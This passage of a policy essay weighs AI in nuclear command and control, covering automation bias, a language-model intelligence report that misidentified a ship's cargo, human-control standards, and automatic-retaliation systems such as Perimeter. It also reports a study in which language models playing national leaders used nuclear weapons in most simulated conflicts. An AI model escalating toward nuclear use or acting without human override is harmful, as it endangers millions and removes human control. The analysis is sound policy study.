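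In that scenario, the missile's flight time sets the deadline. Organizations can also create time pressure themselves, and Amoroso and colleagues cite Israel's reported use of AI to find bombing targets in Gaza as an example. Unnamed Israeli sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One said that staff felt judged by how many targets they produced. Another, speaking of a system called Lavender, described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

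These are allegations about conventional bombing, where no incoming missile limited the time to decide. They bear on nuclear warning because they suggest that an institution can demand faster work and so use up whatever time its software saves. Personal incentives may add to the pressure, because an officer who wrongly overrides the machine will take the blame himself, while one who follows its bad advice can blame the machine.

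### Loss of skill

Even a commander with enough time to decide may be out of practice. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, start from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who prized a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation at a glance. They argue that this intuition grows through practice and needs experience to sustain it, and that AI-supported command gradually erodes both. They draw on military theory and do not measure how quickly officers lose the skill.

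Nuclear warning is an especially difficult case because no officer has experience of a real attack. Officers learn from exercises, test launches and puzzling signals that turn out to be harmless. Software that resolved the puzzling signals without involving them would save them work, but it would also take away much of their practice. The first truly ambiguous signal they had to judge would then be one the software could not resolve.

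Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same models and nobody is left to notice what those models miss. This would undermine the American rule that a warning should rest on both satellites and radars. If one model interprets the data from both, a single flaw in that model could produce the same error in both readings.

### Conventional systems that feed the nuclear picture

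Even if a government kept AI out of NC3, its leaders would still enter a nuclear crisis with beliefs formed outside that system, from intelligence reports and the conventional fighting. Shanahan's worry about the unlabeled use of language models extends to AI in the sensors, weapons and networks that shape those beliefs. TechSpot reported that Anthony Cotton, when he led US Strategic Command, also called for research into "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes".

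An incident in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, was close to what Shanahan had described. A report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and forces began planning to intercept it. According to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with a language model. Officials called off the operation after finding that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). CNN broke the story in September (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026).

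CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one of them. No nuclear alert is known to have followed. Even so, an analyst working well outside NC3 had introduced a false belief about a nuclear matter, and commanders of one nuclear-armed state had begun preparing to use force against a ship belonging to another. The incident also counts as a success for human checking, but planning to board a ship leaves time to recheck the intelligence, which a missile warning may not.

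*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was using Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven system in the same war. Kimball points to the further danger that AI-planned conventional strikes could hit sites connected to an enemy's nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation. The attacker might regard such a site as an ordinary command post, while the defender might see the strike as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

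### Extended meaningful human control

Amoroso and colleagues have turned these worries into a standard, starting from a 2021 International Committee of the Red Cross paper on autonomous weapons. As they restate it, people must be able to judge whether a weapon is limited to legitimate military targets and to intervene if it is not, which requires limits on how long, how widely and on what scale it operates. The main risk of decision-support software, which applies no force itself, is a distorted picture of the world, so their "extended" version of meaningful human control concerns what people can find out and judge.

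It requires human decision-makers to be in a position to do four things:

- assess whether the system's perceptual inferences are true, for example whether the objects it labels as missiles really are missiles;
- form considered and well-informed judgments about its recommendations;
- evaluate the likely real-world effects of acting on those inferences and recommendations;
- filter the information and advice it gives them.

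Amoroso and colleagues then propose three elements for putting the standard into practice. First, designers should fit the software to the limits of human attention under stress by presenting output people can interpret, leaving out irrelevant detail, warning users when they are likely to rely on it too heavily, and slowing the process down where the stakes are high. Second, governments should define who is responsible for what when the system is designed, deployed and used. Third, training should teach "reflective skepticism" as well as procedures, partly because marketing gives users an inflated idea of what AI can do. They would prefer a binding treaty to this effect, but would accept national doctrine and military manuals if a treaty isn't possible.

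Amoroso and colleagues anticipate the reply that extending control to the information behind the decision is unnecessary because a human always makes the final decision. They argue that one purpose of that human is to catch errors the system cannot catch itself. Someone without the time, information or freedom to dissent cannot do this, which leaves only a "procedural façade of control". Such errors also matter legally. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it left open the extreme case of self-defense in which a state's survival was at stake. A leader acting on a false warning might sincerely believe he was in that situation, and Amoroso and colleagues note that lawyers have hardly explored such mistakes.

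The standard is clearer than "human in the loop", but it leaves open who has to meet it. No president can judge in six minutes whether a model has interpreted infrared data correctly. Warning officers might be able to, while the president considers the consequences of each option. Control would then be shared by several people, and it would fail if any of them merely passed on the software's output.

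### Keeping AI out, or admitting it on conditions

Someone who accepts all of this could conclude that AI should have no role in nuclear warning or advice, but few of the best-known critics go that far. Alice Saltini, then at the European Leadership Network, a think tank in London, came close in 2023 by calling for a moratorium on integrating AI into nuclear decision-making. Senator Gillibrand's unsuccessful proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting would have put part of this stricter view into American law.

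Paul Scharre took a more limited position in the *PONI Live Debate* held by CSIS, a Washington think tank. He opposed the motion that the United States should increase its reliance on AI to enhance decision-making in NC3. Opposing an increase is compatible with keeping the existing reliance on AI, and Scharre and Depp have written about both opportunities and risks.

Most of the others would accept AI on conditions. Shanahan says the goal is not to halt adoption. He wants detailed studies that also cover neighboring conventional systems, and would accept prohibitions where those studies show the combined effects to be bad enough. Kimball calls for regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that lead toward nuclear escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) accepts uses such as planning and predictive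 maintenance if governments put human judgment and the avoidance of catastrophe first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* would have officials assess the risks of each use, an approach that leads toward fail-safe reviews and numerical limits on risk. These views are sometimes close to those of AI's supporters. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes Shanahan's warnings and describes AI's role as limited in its title.

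The stricter view has more force when time is short. Shanahan concedes that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. If a president has six minutes to decide, telling him that a language model drafted his briefing would do little good, so any useful checking has to happen beforehand. But Shanahan also says that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, which limits what that checking can achieve. With days or weeks to deliberate, advisers could question a model's assessment much as they would a human analyst's.

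A ban would also need a defined scope. If it covered only NC3, it would not have applied to the report on the Chinese ship. To apply to that report, it would have to cover ordinary military intelligence, where the United States already depends on AI and shows no sign of giving it up.

### Staff and computers have always filtered

One objection to this view is that no leader has ever seen the raw facts. Presidents have always depended on officers who chose what to tell them and planners who wrote the options in advance, and computers have screened radar returns since the Cold War. Human staff can be biased, ambitious or afraid of bringing bad news. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes the related point that political and military choices will always determine whether anyone uses nuclear weapons.

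Shanahan grants part of this, writing that some of the effects might not differ much from those of the pre-AI era, but that several failures compounding one another could be catastrophic. The critics' other arguments suggest more specific differences. A president can ask an adviser how he knows something and see whether he hesitates, and an engineer can usually find the faulty rule in older software, but a learned model may allow neither check. Many offices can also use copies of the same model at once, so apparent agreement among separate analysts may be one error repeated. The decision remains political, as AI Frontiers says, but politicians base it on what they think the other side has done.

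This is a good reply to the claim that nothing has changed, but it does less to show that control was adequate before. A president in 1980 with six minutes, a warning he could not check and a book of prepared options would also have failed the test that Amoroso and colleagues propose. Anyone who applies their standard consistently has to object to launch on warning, with or without AI. Kimball accepts this, and his proposals include moving away from nuclear postures that call for prompt retaliation.

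## The view that AI can improve human control

Supporters of AI in nuclear operations argue that better software might give presidents more control than they have ever had, because presidents have always depended on warnings they could not check and options they did not write. Most supporters would still leave the launch decision to a human. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, then responsible for strategic deterrence on the US Air Force staff, told a 2025 panel that "there will always be a human making the decision", according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025).

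Supporters of this view claim benefits ranging from ordering spare parts on time to predicting how China would answer a nuclear strike. The risk that comes with each benefit depends largely on how close the software has to be to the launch decision. Software that orders parts can run far from the president, but a live prediction of China's response would reach the president in the middle of a crisis.

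### Lin's five principles

Herbert Lin, who later warned with Slovic that today's AI could set off a nuclear war, weighed costs against benefits in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. He knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a launch. At the other extreme, nobody objects when auto-complete finishes a word in a report about missile parts. He offers five principles for the uses in between:

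1. Humans remain the most important element of nuclear command and control, partly because these decisions call for wisdom, compassion and mercy.
2. The risks of AI depend on the rest of a country's nuclear posture, such as whether it keeps missiles that it might have to launch on warning.
3. States are very unlikely to agree on acceptable limits, because they could not verify them.
4. A state can reduce the risks of its own AI by choosing carefully where to use it.
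5. In the right places, AI could strengthen human control over nuclear weapons.

To help people decide where to use AI, Lin lists six conditions that each make a use less risky: mistakes do little harm, companies already do something similar, people have time to review the output, they can compare it with a known right answer, the rest of the system works without the AI, and somebody can limit the damage if the AI fails. Predictive maintenance, which means replacing parts shortly before they break, fits these conditions well, while software that recommends a response to incoming missiles fits them poorly.

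Lin admits that the conditions have no common scale, so he suggests counting how many a use of AI meets. This works when a use meets nearly all of the conditions or almost none, but it helps less in between. For example, a warning system might have a removable AI component and a clear record of past missile tests to learn from, but a single mistake could still kill millions of people.

### Warning data

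Austin Long of MIT, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, is more optimistic about AI in early warning. He set out his view for a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists, which is summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Long thinks a machine-learning model could improve on today's automated processing by comparing a new signal with records of earlier launches. It could also quickly add intelligence about whether the adversary had raised the readiness of its forces or sent out more submarines. He thinks the added risk of a false alarm is "likely modest" compared with the existing system's risk.

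That is the right comparison, but Long gives no error rates for either system. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) also list improved confidence in warning as an opportunity. They drew this point from interviews with 32 specialists and do not present it as a consensus.

Lin is more doubtful. He argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains exactly the data that an attack would produce. To catch the error, somebody had to look beyond that data. (Software connected directly to the satellites and radars, before the point where the tape entered the system, would have seen nothing unusual.)

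Long's readiness data would give officers evidence beyond the sensors, but its effect would depend on the circumstances. Suppose an alarm is 1,000 times more likely to appear during a real attack than at any other time. If the chance of an attack is one in a million, the alarm raises it to about one in a thousand, so officers can reasonably expect a fault. If a crisis has already raised the chance to one in a thousand, the same alarm raises it to about 50 percent. Readiness data would therefore help officers dismiss false alarms in quiet times but make false alarms more convincing in a crisis, when a president is most likely to act on them.

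This use requires AI at the start of the chain that leads to the president. AI can provide some of the benefit further from the president's decision, in the weeks before an attack. STRATCOM's commander, Richard Correll, expects AI to flag signs of change long before a human analyst would notice them, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Analysts would then have days to find out whether those signs mean anything.

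### Faults, intrusions and access

On the same 2025 panel as Gebara, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force said that AI could find patterns in cybersecurity data and help officers fix equipment before it failed. The Federation of American Scientists recommends starting with bounded uses like these, including searching for software vulnerabilities. Engineers can run that search on a copy of the software months before a crisis and confirm each flaw themselves. Software that stops intruders, however, has to run on the live network and may have to act before anyone can review what it does.

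Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants AI to choose the fastest and safest route for a launch order, because he thinks no human operator could work out which of a hundred paths an enemy had compromised. Long places this among the lower-risk uses, although Hays rates it a medium risk. The software would operate after the president's decision and could not influence it. But a failure could stop a valid order from arriving, so the software affects the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

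Neuman gives humans a narrow role. He insists on a human in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, and he wants that person to make sure that "the data that's being transmitted is exactly right". Somebody could do this job well without exercising the wider judgment that critics want from human control.

Lin's main examples of AI strengthening human control concern the people who have access to the weapons. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program continuously evaluates everyone with nuclear duties for signs such as debt, drug use, emotional disorders and security violations. This produces more information than supervisors can easily read. AI could flag worrying cases for a person to review, and could help confirm people's identity at the door using traits such as how they walk. It might wrongly flag a reliable officer, but the officer would have time to contest it. None of this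 requires involving AI in the launch decision, and it serves the "never" half of the requirement by keeping unreliable people away from the weapons.

### Options for the president

General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, gave the clearest official example of this benefit in November 2024. Cotton said that if the president asked him how to carry out something the president wanted, he would have to promise an answer "in a couple of hours". He hoped AI would let him offer options in "a couple of minutes". He was thinking of intelligence data and the status of his forces, and said he did not want anything like the computer in the film *WarGames*, which nearly starts a nuclear war.

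In Cotton's example, the prepared plans do not cover the request. A president with six minutes would probably have to choose from them anyway. The time saved therefore matters most in a slower crisis, where waiting two hours for an answer may do little harm.

Long imagines step-by-step changes to the "Black Book", a binder that presidents would use to make an urgent nuclear decision. Staff could put the same pages on a tablet, then add three-dimensional displays, then link them to databases. Next, the software could offer information that the president seemed to want but didn't know how to ask for. Finally, it could recommend courses of action with their advantages and drawbacks. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but probably adds risk.

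The early steps don't need AI. A designer can use ordinary software to make a confusing page clear, then test it with former officials who are under no time pressure. AI becomes necessary only when the software has to infer what the president wants or advise him, and at that point it is part of the decision. Participants at the roundtable thought that decision support could present extreme risks.

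### Planning and maintenance

Long considers planning one of the safer areas, and AI already contributes to it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for much of the first sorting of the satellite images that American targeting relies on. Long says this has not produced risky results so far, and he thinks it may help prevent errors such as the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. He was writing before the false report about the Chinese ship. That report came from a language model, not image-sorting software, but planners use intelligence from both.

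Peacetime planning meets one of Lin's most useful conditions, that people have time to review the output. He contrasts choosing targets in advance with choosing them during an attack. An officer can take a week to check whether a proposed cruise missile route makes sense, and can compare it with the route the existing software would have chosen.

Long also describes a planning tool for use during a nuclear war. If a missile failed at launch, AI could find another to cover its target and identify any targets this would leave uncovered. He suggests that this efficiency might let a state keep fewer weapons. But he places the tool at the risky end of the range of uses, even if it could act only with presidential authorization. It can't be used further from a launch, because it is useful only while the missiles are flying.

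Maintenance and logistics are the least controversial uses. Long thinks AI might help prevent mistakes like those the Air Force made in 2007, when it mishandled nuclear weapons and components. He also counts routine updates of cryptographic keys among the modest risks, which seems to understate the danger. A badly managed key update could leave a crew unable to confirm a genuine order, whereas a wrong forecast about a pump may ground one aircraft.

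Even software that is safe in the support role it was bought for may gradually be given more sensitive tasks, a risk the Federation of American Scientists calls "function creep". It recommends a new review, new testing and fresh authorization before each such change. Without that rule, a planning tool that has performed well for three years would be an obvious choice for use in a crisis.

### How a conflict might escalate

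Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation argues for using AI much closer to the decision. In an August 2026 commentary, first published by RealClear Defense and reprinted by Heritage, he says the Pentagon should use AI, including language models, to estimate how an adversary would react to American strikes. The model would draw on profiles of Chinese leaders, their assumed goals, the positions of all forces and how much each side believed was at stake. Peters says humans should never give up authority over courses of action or targets.

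Peters gives the example of a conventional American attack that destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan. An AI model might predict a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam, and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would use these figures as one input among several. Peters concludes that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, "then it's irresponsible not to use them."

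It is hard to find out whether AI can improve human control. By ordinary statistical standards, it would take about 70 comparable crises to tell a true 10 percent risk of nuclear use from a true 20 percent risk, and there have been none. Lin names judgments of intent as risky for AI because they have no clear right answer to check against. Keay and Peters (2025), in *Learning to Love the Bomb?*, concede that conclusions about limited nuclear war are "inevitably provisional", since nobody has ever fought one. Human experts have the same problem, but a figure like 10 percent sounds more like a measurement than "I think they might go nuclear" does.

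Peters also cites a King's College London study in which language models playing national leaders used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts. He takes this as a reason to keep AI out of the launch decision. It is also a reason for concern about using AI for prediction, because a model that readily uses nuclear weapons in simulations may predict that others will too. But playing a leader is a different task from forecasting what one will do, and the study did not establish how well models forecast.

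Planners could get much of what Peters wants without a live forecast. They could use AI in peacetime war games to look for Chinese reactions they had overlooked, then debate those reactions for months. An idea from such a game can be useful even if the probability assigned to it is wrong. Planners would lose the ability to feed in events as they happened, which is the part of Peters's proposal that most requires AI close to a nuclear decision.

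### Whether faster software gives leaders more time

Several of these benefits depend on AI saving time. Lin, for instance, says that AI could help resolve conflicting warning signals faster. If officers finish assessing a warning two minutes sooner and the deadline stays the same, the president has two more minutes to think.

However, the deadline for a launch decision may change, and even if it doesn't, the president may not get the minutes that AI saves. Officers might come to expect a quicker answer because the briefing began sooner. Planners might use the saved time to justify keeping a posture that depends on a fast launch. An adversary that saw American decisions speeding up might fear losing its own forces and move missiles closer or prepare to launch earlier.

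Invented figures make the possibilities easier to compare. In this example, AI cuts the time from detection to briefing from five minutes to three:

| Case | Detection to briefing | Briefing to order | Unused time before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 0 |
| The president gets the saved time | 3 minutes | 8 minutes | 0 |
| Procedures speed up | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
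| An adversary shortens the attack by two minutes | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 0 |

The military's public statements fit more than one of these cases. Neuman called speed "probably the most critical thing" and said that without AI "we're going to lose". Cotton spoke of "better informed and more timely decisions". An officer could say this whether they wanted the president to think for longer or the order to be sent sooner.

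Critics say the technology itself is designed to speed up decisions. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes the systems of all nine nuclear-armed states as "specifically engineered to compress the interval between detection and decision". Too little is public about most of those states' systems to support that claim. A panelist at the February roundtable argued more cautiously that delay can itself calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human contacts move slowly. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts this view with the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy of January 2026, which treats AI adoption as a race.

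Exercises could provide some of the evidence. Officers could record when the sensors detected the simulated attack, when the briefing began and when the person playing the president gave an order, with and without the software. If AI gives leaders longer to decide, the time from the start of the briefing to the order should grow by roughly what the software saves. If the order comes earlier instead, the organization has used the savings to act sooner. Officers could also record how the players used any extra minutes, because asking for another radar reading or telephoning Moscow would help a president more clearly than reading a longer list of options.

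Written procedures would also offer evidence of whether AI gives decision-makers more time to think. A government that meant to protect that time could set a minimum period for deliberation when the warning allowed it, and keep that minimum when the software got faster. If successive versions of the procedures instead had officers expecting an answer sooner, the claim about extra time would look weak.

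An adversary's response is harder to judge, because it would take years and could have other causes. If China moved toward launch on warning after the United States adopted faster software, the software might have contributed, but China might have done it anyway. In the last row of the table, the cause determines whether the software helped the president. If the adversary would have shortened its attack anyway, a president without AI would have had only four minutes, so the software gave him two more. If the software provoked the change, he gained nothing, and the adversary's leaders may now have less time as well. Analysts could compare changes in missile deployments and alert practices with when each side adopted AI and with the reasons its officials gave, which could make one explanation more likely but would rarely prove it.

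Lin's principle about nuclear posture suggests that a state could gain more time for a decision by giving up its silo-based missiles, which make launch on warning tempting. Lin takes no position on this, and opponents consider the military disadvantages too great. But a president without such missiles could wait hours to learn what had happened, whereas faster processing of a warning can save only a few minutes.

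## The view that automatic retaliation would deter better

A few strategists question whether a human should always decide. An enemy that thinks a president might hesitate, or might already be dead, may be tempted to strike first. A machine that retaliated by itself would remove that temptation. Hardly any specialists recommend building one, but the Soviet Union came close to doing so, and two American writers have proposed a version that uses AI.

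Supporters of automatic retaliation have two separate worries: that a leader would be unwilling to carry out a nuclear threat, and that he would be unable to.

### Threats that leave something to chance

In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling studied whether states would be willing to carry out their nuclear threats. When two states can each destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, a threat to start a nuclear war over a smaller dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. For this reason, Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

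Schelling answered that a state could threaten to raise the risk of war without threatening to start one deliberately. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But if one moves toward the edge, a fall becomes more likely, and the other may give in to make him stop.

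Schelling also used the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window, and makes sure the other driver sees it, makes his threat not to swerve believable. He can no longer turn away, whereas the climber can still step back. A launch system is like the driver if nobody can switch it off, and like the climber if somebody can.

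Putting missiles on high alert also raises the risk of war, but somebody still has to choose to launch them, whereas an automated system can launch without anyone making that choice. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter, who points out that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

The worry about ability is that a surprise attack might kill everyone who could order retaliation, or cut them off from the forces. Few people doubt that a country would want to retaliate after a major nuclear attack on its homeland, so the machine's purpose here is to make sure the forces receive an order.

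### Perimeter

Soviet engineers designed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, so that the country could retaliate even if an attack cut off its general staff. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) brought the system to public attention, using interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. By Blair's account, the general staff had to activate the system first. If it then detected both a break in communications with the general staff and nuclear explosions nearby, it would launch rockets that broadcast a firing order to the surviving missiles, which would launch without any action by their crews. Blair wrote that the Soviets had exercised the system in November 1984.

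Public accounts differ on the role of the people inside Perimeter. Blair described a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else was automatic. The journalist David Hoffman wrote in an obituary of the Perimeter developer Valery Yarynich (West Hawaii Today, 2012) that a handful of duty officers in deep bunkers might have had to decide whether to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise describe a system that passed launch authority to a lower-level official.

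If Blair was right, the crew was in the loop but had little real control. In Hoffman's account, Perimeter mainly delegated the decision to junior officers, so a human would still have made it. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Yarynich was a source for both.

The United States dealt with the same fear by relying more on people. According to Blair, American commanders had authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

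The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which limited its value as a deterrent. Yarynich told Hoffman that this was "utter stupidity", since a retaliatory system deters only an enemy who knows about it. Even a secret system could have given leaders who trusted it less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because retaliation would follow even if they waited and were killed. The best argument for Perimeter may be that it could give humans more time to decide. But there is no public evidence that Soviet leaders would have waited longer because of it.

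Little is certain about Perimeter today. Hoffman says it entered service in 1985, while Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, gives 1986, citing the Russian defense ministry's website. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it existed and was on combat duty. Ryabikhin calls its capabilities unknown, says most claims about it come from rumor, and treats a report that it now relies on AI software as unconfirmed. According to The Moscow Times (2020), Vladimir Putin urged officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, but this doesn't establish Perimeter's current status.

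Viktor Yesin, a former senior officer of the missile forces, said in 2018 that Perimeter was working and had even been improved. When his interviewer asked whether it guaranteed retaliation, he replied that by then Russia could launch "only the missiles which survive", according to the translation on the blog Russian Defense Policy. Even if Perimeter guaranteed the launch order, Russia could not fire missiles that the enemy had already destroyed.

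### The American proposal

Adam Lowther, then at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, and Curtis McGiffin of the Air Force Institute of Technology proposed an American system for automatic retaliation in August 2019. Their article, *America Needs a Dead Hand*, first appeared in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security.

Lowther and McGiffin were mainly concerned that new weapons would leave even less time to respond than the 15 to 30 minutes of an ordinary missile attack. They quote a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Stealthy cruise missiles could shorten the warning further, and might destroy parts of the command system before the president could use it.

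Under the proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. AI would then detect an attack, choose the appropriate response from the approved list and direct the forces to carry it out, without a human judging whether the attack was real.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) noted "eerie similarities" between Lowther and McGiffin's proposal and the Soviet system, Perimeter. The differences are at least as important. Lowther and McGiffin themselves stress that their system would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. In Blair's account, Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. A system meant to respond before a missile with a six-minute flight time lands could not wait for explosions and would have to rely on the warning sensors.

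The article is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin offer AI as the fourth of four options, after a stronger ability to retaliate, a policy of striking first on intelligence of an attack, and putting adversaries under the same time pressure. They admit that AI is "no panacea" and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by repeated play, the way a computer learns Go. They also say their primary concern is not which option the United States picks. Lowther (2019) explained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that the title was provocative to attract readers. But he and McGiffin returned to the idea in March 2024 in another War on the Rocks article, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever".

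### Testing whether automated threats work

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, have run the main experiments on whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. They surveyed two samples of the British public and one of British members of parliament (MPs). Everyone read about an imagined crisis in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

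The warning came in three versions. The first was vague and did not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed his red line. In the third, he added that AI would launch it automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Members of the public read the vague version and then one of the other two, while the MPs read all three.

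In the first survey, Schwartz and Horowitz also told participants whether Putin or a computer would have the final say. They removed that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might include an override. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that Putin controlled.

| What the automated threat changed | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
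|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | Up 12 points | Up | No significant change (38.5% and 39.1%) |
| Willingness to concede | Strong opposition to crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20% | No significant change | Support for crossing the line fell 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up 13 points | Up | No significant change (26.3% and 28.2%) |

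The public results fit the theory fairly well, but the MPs' results are harder to reconcile with it, because the MPs became more willing to back down even though they did not think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to voters. The experiment tested neither explanation. The sample was also small, so a change of nine percentage points is a net change of about ten MPs.

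Making the threat explicit mattered more to the MPs than automating it. An explicit threat raised their opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale compared with a vague threat, and automation added only 0.18. A leader could get most of the effect by making an open nuclear threat and keeping the launch decision for himself.

Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemy of this. In their August 2026 article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that verification would be extremely hard and that states would be tempted to bluff to get the advantage without the danger. They argue that a threat can work even if the enemy does not fully believe it. They call changes of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest".

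The experiments provide little evidence about the Lowther and McGiffin proposal. They tested whether an aggressor could use automation to keep NATO out of a country it had invaded, whereas Lowther and McGiffin wanted to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. The threat to retaliate for such an attack is already credible, so automating it would add less.

Schwartz and Horowitz say that NATO countries should avoid automated launch because of the risks of malfunction, hacking, automation bias and escalation. They want states to protect their ability to retaliate, threaten sanctions against anyone who develops an automated system, and rehearse how to respond to an automated threat. They also favor a binding international ban, written into each country's domestic law, although they think compliance might be impossible to verify.

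### False alarms and the power to stop

The most obvious danger is that the machine launches by mistake. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argued in War on the Rocks in 2024 that automated systems often lack the understanding of context that let the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reject a false warning in 1983. An earlier reply to Lowther and McGiffin, also in War on the Rocks, called their idea "a recipe for disaster" and argued that they overestimated both the threat and the usefulness of future automation.

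People make mistakes too. Ryabikhin reports that the chief designers of Russia's early-warning system defended its automation by arguing that experts had written and checked the algorithm, while an operator has less training and is subject to emotion. The system sends warnings automatically, and an operator can only argue, through a separate channel, that one should be blocked. The designers' argument is reasonable for automating a warning, because leaders can still disbelieve the warning, but it is much weaker for automating a launch.

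Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack is one in 1,000 each year, and that automatic retaliation would reduce it by a tenth. The system would then prevent one attack every 10,000 years on average. To make nuclear war less likely overall, it would have to launch by mistake less than once every 10,000 years on average. A few decades of trouble-free operation could not show that it met this standard.

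Perimeter's launch conditions included a nuclear explosion, which would have protected it from many false alarms, such as those caused by faulty radar readings. The American proposal lacks that protection. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch by Perimeter was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis, when leaders would also be most likely to activate it.

Keeping an override would reduce the danger but weaken the threat. If Putin can cancel an automatic launch, NATO can hope that he will, and the automated threat becomes much like an ordinary one. Without an override, the threat is more credible, but he loses the power to stop a launch set off by a stray aircraft or to end a war after the first exchange.

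### Rivals and submarines

In Schelling's game, throwing out the steering wheel wins only if the other driver can still steer, and if both drivers do it, they crash. A rival that felt threatened by an automated system might build its own, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI and Nuclear Analysis and Recommendations* (2023) warns of "artificial escalation", in which opposing AI systems react to each other's moves in a feedback loop. A mild precedent is the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars of value in minutes, although the market recovered and a destroyed city would not.

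Fear of losing control could still push states toward automatic retaliation. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes war games in which players who feared losing their command systems wanted to automate launch. But if an enemy can get into those systems, automation might make matters worse by letting an intruder cause a launch as well as prevent one.

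A country with missile submarines has a safer way to guarantee retaliation, since the submarines could survive a first strike and fire later. Lowther and McGiffin list a stronger retaliatory force as their first option and accept that it could deter an attack. They object that the country would have to absorb the first strike, which would kill many people and perhaps its leaders.

Submarines do not fully answer the last objection, since a surviving crew still needs an order. But people can supply that order, as they do through Britain's letters of last resort and did in the United States when authority was delegated to commanders. Delegation creates the risk that an officer might launch without good reason, but the officer can also decide not to launch.

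This answer is less useful to some states. In the ChinaTalk interview, former American officials argued that the United States does not need an automated chain of command but that Russia does. One likely reason is that Russia relies more heavily on land-based missiles. North Korea has a small arsenal and a leader with good reason to fear assassination. Its 2022 nuclear law calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system, though this could mean standing orders to officers rather than a computerized launch.

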